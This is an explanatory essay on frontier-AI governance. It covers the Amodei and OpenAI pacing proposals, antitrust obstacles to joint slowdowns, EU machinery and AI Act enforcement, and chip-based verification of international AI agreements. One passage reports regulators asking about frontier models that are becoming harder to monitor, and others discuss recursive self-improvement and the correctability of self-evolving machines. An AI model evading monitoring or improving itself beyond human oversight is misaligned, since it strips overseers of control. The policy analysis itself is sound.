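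The evaluators matter because companies whose restraint depends on their rivals need to know what those rivals are doing. Under Amodei's plan, they would come from outside organizations and have continuing access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, much as employees do. They could investigate incidents and publish their findings, within limits set by confidentiality and security. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

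On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It sets out what companies "should" do but contains no penalties for companies that don't. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force.

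Meta joined the accord, although its chief executive had rejected coordination two weeks earlier. The weak wording probably helped, since a company gives up little by agreeing that it should have good controls. A signatory that ignores the accord would face criticism and perhaps a call from Clayton. Amodei welcomed the accord, but he also argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

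### Why rivals cannot simply promise to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic could each announce a pause independently, but agreeing with each other to pause would be legally risky. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to train fewer models or release them later would restrict what customers can buy, as cartel agreements do.

A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether less competition might be safer. It said that such arguments should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from the law.

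Competition law still lets rivals cooperate in many ways. Many industries write technical standards jointly, and AI companies can publish safety research for everyone to use. A joint slowdown is much closer to what the law forbids. Amodei therefore suggested in September that governments might have to host the discussions and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The exemptions would need careful drafting, because a broad one could also protect an agreement to keep prices high.

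Without an exemption, companies that want to cooperate can only act separately and hope that others follow. Amodei presented Anthropic's delay this way, saying he hoped its steps would be useful to others. In a stag hunt, this works less well than a promise, because each company can see what the others did last month but may not be able to ask them to commit to what they will do next month. A statute would remove this problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

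### Two proposals on the same day

Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for common rules on 30 November. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had already asked in June for binding regulation that would let governments block or reverse the release of unsafe models. In his second essay on pacing, he writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he compares AI with aviation and medicines, where compliance is already compulsory.

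Amodei's proposed law would require frontier developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, as in bank supervision. A qualified agency, such as the US government's CAISSI, would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching safeguards. Amodei gives no figures for these thresholds.

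He gives figures for a waiting period meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the period, and there would probably be exceptions for safety research. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

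The wait sets a minimum time between generations, however fast AI does the research. A company could complete at most about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, and about six with a 60-day wait. It could try to evade the rule by making many small improvements, none significant on its own, so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how the law measured capability.

Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 steps a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the waits would total twelve weeks. Amodei calls the trial a first small step. Choosing 14 days rather than 60 is about what one would expect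 from a company that wants a rule but does not want to be the only one following it.

Mowshowitz supports the proposals but does not yet see how they would be enforced. He points out that the major laboratories already test their models, and that a company could write a risk assessment that satisfied the law without revealing much. The obvious answer is Amodei's proposal to let the agency block a model, provided that the agency has enough expertise to know when to do so.

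In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. They argue that people could lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would also have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Before passing the first, they would have to show they could reliably monitor what the model was doing.

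*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without falling behind. This makes OpenAI a conditional complier. It has shown that it will sometimes hold back alone, but it wants common standards so that it does not have to do so again.

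To locate the thresholds, Altman and Brockman would use perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text in N pieces, called tokens, and gives each token that actually comes next a probability p. The perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is useful because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas an examination cannot measure further progress once a model reaches full marks.

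Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another splits the same text into 50 longer tokens and gives each 1/16. Both assign the whole text the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16. Companies would have to agree on a text and a common unit, and make sure that nobody had trained on the text.

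OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose essay of 22 November led up to the proposal, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second omission is serious because a company could make a model much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI has published its own progress on the measure, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

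Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar imbalance in an earlier OpenAI proposal. That proposal gave far more detail on preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal law, than on measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Amodei's plan is the more complete of the two from November because he says who would stop a company that refused. Both plans still need a measure of capability that rivals would accept.

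### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies steer regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. After the September essay, Sacks added that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he had no business running Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said this.

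Huang also has an interest, since Amodei wants to stop shipments of advanced chips to China and Nvidia sells them. That does not make his criticism wrong. A better test is whom the law would burden. Amodei says it would apply only to frontier developers. They would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed every rule, and states could pass stricter laws. An established company trying to shield itself would more likely ask for protection from such liability when it follows the rules, and for a ban on stricter state laws. A waiting period would also hurt the company with the newest model most, because it would lose its head start in using that model.

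The definition of a frontier developer could undo this. According to Hot Air, sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while today's frontier models take about 10²⁷. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. If the account is accurate, the law would cover companies using about a hundredth of the leaders' computing power, which seems to conflict with Amodei's assurance. Raising the threshold would largely resolve the conflict.

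Hot Air also claims that the organizations likely to supply evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article offers little proof of its more lurid claims, but licensed evaluators would still need rules about who pays them and who they used to work for.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. He complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, because the Pentagon punished it for its contract terms, and the government could also use a power to block training against companies it disliked. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking, which would give a company something to appeal against. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite, consider executive pressure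 of the kind the government used in June less transparent and less accountable than a statute.

### China as the holdout

President Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China would catch up. He dismissed the September proposal by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and Chinese officials did not welcome Amodei's ideas. Hot Air reports that a foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one capability index.

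Amodei agrees that democracies should stay ahead, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting a complete pause. He would also slow China down by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off its remote access to data centres. American companies could then use part of their lead to be more cautious.

Whether the lead is large enough depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than six to twelve months, while Mowshowitz thinks the United States is further ahead than that. Two waits of 60 to 90 days in a year add up to four to six months, but they would shorten the lead by less than that, because companies could keep working with their older models in the meantime. If the lead is as small as the comparison with Kimi suggests, however, even one wait might use it up.

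The objection is strongest if the danger depends on who gets the most powerful system first, and weaker if the danger is accidents. A law that stops an American AI agent from breaking into a hospital's computers protects the hospital from that agent, whatever a laboratory in Beijing does. The law would therefore keep much of its benefit even if China held out, as the mine ban did without Russia.

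Other critics find Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince him.

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders want a bill. They will have to decide what happens to state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a dispute on 1 December over the proposed Frontier AI Act, which would preempt state rules for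 three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah. Any bill would need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

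## European law that binds companies without their consent

While American companies ask Congress for a law on frontier AI, the European Union already has laws on robots and general-purpose AI models. These laws apply to any company that sells in the EU, whether or not it wanted them, so they are the most direct answer to the objection that safety norms bind only the willing. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, nobody could punish a holdout. Under a statute, a holdout has to obey the law, break it or keep its product out of Europe.

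### Machines that change their own behaviour

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers most things with a drive system and at least one moving part, including factory robots and walking robots, but leaves cars, aircraft and most household appliances to other laws. The manufacturer must identify the hazards of each machine, remove those it can, guard against the others and warn users about any remaining risk. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The regulation sets these duties instead of a general rule like Asimov's First Law.

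Additional requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", such as a robot that adjusts its movements from experience. The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee arising as the behaviour develops. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The system must also block any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the change comes from an operator or from the machine's own learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route, but it could not learn to ignore its speed limit near people.

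The law also addresses tampering by requiring the control system to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks and the machine to collect evidence of any intervention in its software. Mittelstand Cafe's *Neue Maschinenverordnung* notes that a person who substantially modifies a machine may legally become its manufacturer, with a manufacturer's duties. The law can therefore apply to an owner who makes a robot dangerous after buying it, which the robot makers' pledge could not.

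### The right to sell as a lever

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must check it against the safety requirements, a process called conformity assessment, and put the CE marking on it. For most machines the manufacturer may do the assessment itself. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six riskier categories that must be assessed by a third party. Two of them involve machine learning, namely safety components with self-evolving behaviour and machinery with such safety systems built in.

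The third party is a testing organization called a notified body. It examines the design, approves the manufacturer's quality system or checks each unit. When a system is built into a robot, the compulsory check covers only that system. A robot that uses machine learning only to sort parts may need no outside check.

The manufacturer signs a declaration that the machine complies, and so takes legal responsibility for it. In return, no EU country may block a compliant machine for reasons that the regulation covers, so one assessment is enough to sell it in all 27. The rules also apply to robots that a company gives away or builds for its own use. A company may show a non-compliant machine at a trade fair, but only with a sign saying that it does not comply. Importers and distributors have duties too, so the authorities can hold someone in the EU responsible when the factory is on another continent.

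If a national authority finds that a machine is dangerous and breaks the rules, it gives the company a deadline to correct the fault in every such machine the company has supplied in the EU. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or ban sales, withdraw the machine from the supply chain, or recall machines that customers already have. It then informs the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other EU governments. If none objects within three months, every EU country must take similar measures. If one does object, the Commission decides. Authorities can also act against a machine that meets all the requirements but turns out to be dangerous. Each country sets its own penalties, which may include criminal ones.

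A careless notified body in one country can let a dangerous robot into the whole EU market, which makes admission a weakest-link problem. Removal is closer to a best-shot problem, because one alert authority can start a removal that spreads across the EU. A company therefore gains less from finding a lenient country. But an authority must first notice the danger, which may not happen until the robot has hurt somebody.

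### A voluntary code and a compulsory law

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models that many of them run on. Since August 2025, every provider of such a model has had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

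A voluntary Code of Practice, drawn up by 13 independent experts, gives companies a detailed way to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that it had still not signed a year later. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of overreach and that no Chinese companies were on the first list of signatories.

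In the terms used for pledges, Meta is a holdout from the code because it refused to sign, and xAI is a partial holdout because it signed only some chapters. The Act still binds both as firmly as it binds Google. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that does not adhere to the code has to demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission requires the same of xAI for the chapters it did not sign.

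Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories to the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that companies had a choice. But unlike a company that turns down an ordinary pledge, one that turns down the code must still find another way to prove that it obeys the law.

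### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission could not penalize violations of the rules on general-purpose models during the rules' first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

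The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they reportedly included some developers of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. A missing public summary is much easier for outsiders to notice than a safety test that a company skipped or did badly.

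Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as Mondaq describes them, a company need not answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the office. It is less clear whether a model provider may also decline. If the answers are not good enough, the office can evaluate the model itself.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a press report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about their recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered changes to a model by early December. Companies have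 had to explain themselves to a regulator, but it is not yet known whether this has made their models safer.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule, and F is the fine. If p is the probability that the regulator catches the company and fines it, the fine deters a company that cares only about money when

p × F > G.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. It could skip a safety evaluation and release its model two months early, ahead of a rival. The table shows how high p must be to deter it, depending on how much extra profit it expects. The last column assumes that the Commission imposes only a quarter of the maximum.

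| Gain from the breach | p must exceed, if the fine is €600 million | p must exceed, if the fine is €150 million |
|---|---|---|
| €30 million | 5% | 20% |
| €120 million | 20% | 80% |
| €300 million | 50% | no probability is enough |

With a one-in-three chance of the maximum fine, the company would be deterred only from breaches worth less than 1% of its annual turnover, or about four days' sales. The chance of being fined also matters in the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, where a guaranteed fine above 2 made safety the better choice whatever the rival did. If a company that rushed had only a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to be above 4.

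Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

If the company in the example makes a quarter of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that revenue as profit, three months out of the market would cost it €625 million. Adding the maximum fine brings the total to €1,225 million, which lowers the probability needed to deter the €300 million breach from 50% to about 24%.

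The law caps fines, so the AI Office can strengthen deterrence mainly by getting better at finding breaches. It has opened an anonymous reporting channel for insiders, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the provider. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, points out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without it, a company could skip a safety test at little risk, even though a missing training summary would likely get it into trouble.

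### Armies and police

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to weapons, or to machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. The AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither law would therefore stop an EU government from buying a robot designed to kill, and, as with Asimov's First Law, the government responsible for enforcement would also be the buyer.

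The exemptions do not cover a civilian product just because a military customer buys it. A walking robot designed for warehouses remains under the Machinery Regulation even if an army buys some, because its maker did not design it specially for military use. A chatbot on sale to the public stays under the AI Act when a defence ministry subscribes to it. This protects civilians who work with the robot or use the chatbot, but people an army might target still depend on the law of armed conflict and the talks in Geneva.

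### Companies that stay out of Europe

A company can avoid most of these duties by not offering its product in the EU. European law then does not protect people who work beside its robots in other countries. Software can also do harm in Europe without being sold there. For example, an AI agent on an American server could break into a European hospital's computers. The EU's power over a model that its developer has not released is less certain.

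But companies that stay away give up a large market. B&I's *Maschinenverordnung ab 2027*, a German trade article, argues that manufacturers worldwide will have to adapt their products and safety practices to keep doing business in the EU. Selling the European version everywhere may be cheaper than designing, testing and maintaining a second version for other markets. If manufacturers do that, the law also protects people outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European standards the Brussels effect.

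The effect should be stronger for some duties than for others. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before offering it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But it can easily label AI-generated pictures or restrict a feature for European users only. The large American companies that signed the Code of Practice evidently considered European customers worth some trouble, though this does not show that they would accept much stricter rules.

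### Postponed rules

The EU has delayed part of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

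The delay will still have effects after the new deadlines pass. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This rewards companies for getting their systems onto the market early. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

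Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gained time. She considers the Act too demanding, so she is not accusing the EU of giving up safety. Her criticism still matters for enforcement, because companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare.

The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. It claims that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a person, does not brake, and leaves no record that would let the driver find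 out why.

The regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to record data on their decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But it does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the duty applies to a braking system that learned to recognize people before it left the factory and has not changed since. Even where the duty does apply, the records are for national authorities, not for the driver.

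Moving machinery out of the AI Act is also not the main cause of the gap, because under the new timetable the Act's own rules for AI in products would not have applied before August 2028 either. EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, points out that whether workers end up with weaker protection after that date will depend on what the Commission writes.

The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

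### Pressure from Washington

The Commission may find a breach and still hesitate to punish an American company. Soares recounts that when the Commission announced it would fine Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If such threats work, they lower p in the deterrence calculation, even if the AI Office becomes very good at detecting breaches.

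Before the new powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use them with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Four months have passed, apparently without a fine. But a regulator can hardly finish a major investigation in that time, and the Google case suggests that the Commission is willing to impose a large fine on an American company once it finishes one.

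## Secret cheating and the means of detecting it

The European Commission can order an AI company to hand over documents and can fine it for misleading answers. Nobody has that power over a sovereign state, so a government can sign a safety norm and secretly break it unless the other signatories have a way to find out. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly violated it for nearly twenty years. Researchers who plan agreements on AI hope to make such cheating harder by checking the chips that AI runs on.

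### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and the United Kingdom were its depositaries, which keep the treaty's official documents. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

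In April 1974 the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a civilian-looking agency that developed biological weapons. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and had five large research institutes, three pilot plants and five production plants that could do civilian or military work. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The armed forces had their own laboratories.

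Other governments had one strong hint of Soviet cheating. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but some prominent American scientists found the official story plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and the tanks that grow bacteria for weapons look much like the tanks that grow them for vaccines.

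Two insiders eventually supplied the proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to the United Kingdom in 1989 and described a Soviet biological weapons programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. By then, Biopreparat had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for over fifteen years.

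The British and American governments protested in private but did not resume their own weapons programmes. In January 1991 they got permission to visit several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid what they could. Soviet specialists visited American sites that December. Alibekov, who took part, later wrote that his superiors had always told him the Americans were cheating too, but that he saw no sign of it. If his superiors believed their own claim, inspections in the 1970s might have removed one motive for the programme, though they would not have swayed officials who wanted the weapons anyway.

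In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, banned further work and acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and the United Kingdom, but the visits petered out within a few years. Outsiders never got into the main military laboratories, and Russian officials have since gone back to denying that an offensive programme existed.

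Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

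The Biological Weapons Convention has achieved a good deal despite the Soviet Union's secret violations. It has 189 members, most of which have never tried to make biological weapons, and no government openly claims a right to them. Because the Soviet Union had to disguise its programme, it could not openly threaten anyone with the weapons. When insiders exposed the programme, Yeltsin had to explain why the country had broken international law.

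The honest members of the Biological Weapons Convention could also tolerate being cheated. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, largely because it had nuclear ones, and the Soviet programme did little to change the balance between the two countries. A secret lead in AI might change it a great deal, so an AI agreement would probably need better verification than the convention had.

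The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can help. Its members must declare their stocks and factories, and an international organization in The Hague sends inspectors to check them. By July 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors have had less success finding what members do not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up some 1,300 tonnes, but the organization's investigators later blamed its air force for several further chemical attacks. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but none ever has.

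### Why verification would start with chips

AI presents the same difficulty as biology, since a data centre can train a harmless model one month and a forbidden one the next. Most proposals for verification start with chips because, unlike programs and data, they are not easy to copy and hide. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for starting there: training a frontier model takes large buildings and a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to the chips, and the number of operations a chip performs gives a rough measure of what it can produce.

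Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, whereas Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, could grow anthrax in equipment much like a vaccine maker's.

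In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, which match the strong and weak sides of chemical inspections. Inspectors must check that chips are used as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, which either read the data passing between chips or measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

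### Checking a chip without seeing the model

In 2001 the United States feared that inspectors would learn its companies' secrets. AI companies have the same worry about their models, so people who design verification methods want a check that reveals only whether the company kept the rules.

Suppose a company declares that a group of chips spent March training a model. While the chips work, a device beside them regularly computes a fingerprint of the data going in and out. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The company gives the fingerprints to the inspectors at once and keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick stretches of the work at random, and the company loads the data for those stretches into a small computing cluster that both sides have examined and guard together. The cluster repeats the work, compares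 the fingerprints and runs the tests the agreement requires, such as checking whether the training stayed below a limit. It reports only whether the company passed.

Inspectors can detect false declarations by repeating a small sample of the declared work. If a share f of the work is false and they repeat k randomly chosen stretches of it, they find at least one false stretch with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 5% of the work false, repeating 60 stretches gives them a 95% chance.

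Repeating the declared work does not reveal work that the company left out of its declaration. To find that, inspectors would compare the chips' total use with the use the company declared. If power meters show that the chips ran at full load all month, but the declared training accounts for only three weeks, the company would have to explain what the chips did in the remaining week. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with these checks. AI chips do not always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, and a clever programmer might write code that passes the repetition check while doing something else.

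Rivals who rely on a device to detect cheating must also trust the device. In one design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a small "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed case with the AI chip, monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip, and shuts it down if anyone opens the case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two rival blocs could each supply one of two such processors, and the chip would work only when both gave the same output. Neither bloc could then benefit from a secret weakness in its own processor.

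Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examine one device in a thousand and a cheat has tampered with 1,000 devices, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. If the cheat has tampered with 3,000, the chance is 95%. But a cheat who needs only one compromised device to copy a dangerous model out of the system would almost certainly get it past this test.

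### When cheating would pay

Even good verification only tells the honest side that the other has cheated. Aarne and Petrie ask whether that would be enough to keep two rival powers in an agreement. In their model, a state that cheats first gets a head start in a race for AI dominance. Once the other side finds out, it races too. The value of keeping the agreement is 1. Winning the race is worth W, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the first cheat's chance of winning if it doesn't, neither side gains by cheating as long as

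W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

The game is then a stag hunt. The table shows how low the cheat's chance of winning must be for the agreement to hold.

| Value of winning (W) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | below 70% | below 74% | below 95% |
| 2 | below 53% | below 56% | below 71% |
| 3 | below 35% | below 37% | below 48% |

Aarne and Petrie favour a W of at most 1.5 and a risk of at least 10%. A cheat would then need odds of winning of about three to one, and they think fast detection could prevent a head start that large. But the result depends heavily on W. Each side has a 50% chance of winning an even race, so at W = 2 and a 10% risk, even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. At W = 3, both sides would rather race than sign, even at a 30% risk.

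The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold in their preferred case would fall from 74% to 61%. They also make a slip in one conclusion, writing that the agreement is stable for any head start if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1/W, when their inequality gives 1 − 1/W. The two values are equal when W is 2, but when W is 4, the risk would have to exceed 75%, not 25%.

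### Rules built into the chips

An agreement could go further than verification and have the chips block forbidden work, such as training above a certain size without a safety test. This is the closest real proposal to Asimov's built-in laws. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most member governments had signed the change, so no single government could switch the rules off.

Aarne and Petrie argue that this stricter agreement could be less stable. Under an agreement that only verifies, both sides keep unrestricted chips. If one side catches the other cheating, it can start racing the same day, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Under an agreement with built-in rules, a cheater might spend years secretly preparing a way around the restrictions and then unlock all its chips at once. The honest side would still have restricted chips. It might need the cheater's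 signature to change the rules, and finding its own way around them would take time. The cheater's advantage raises q in the inequality.

An agreement that relies only on verification leaves both sides free to respond to cheating at once. But if it breaks down, both can immediately turn a large stock of chips to everything it prohibited, and the race that follows could be very fast and dangerous. Built-in rules would slow that race. They would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because even an immediate response would then come too late. Aarne and Petrie do not find such a quick advantage plausible at present. On balance, they expect an agreement based on verification to be more stable, provided that it reduces the risks.

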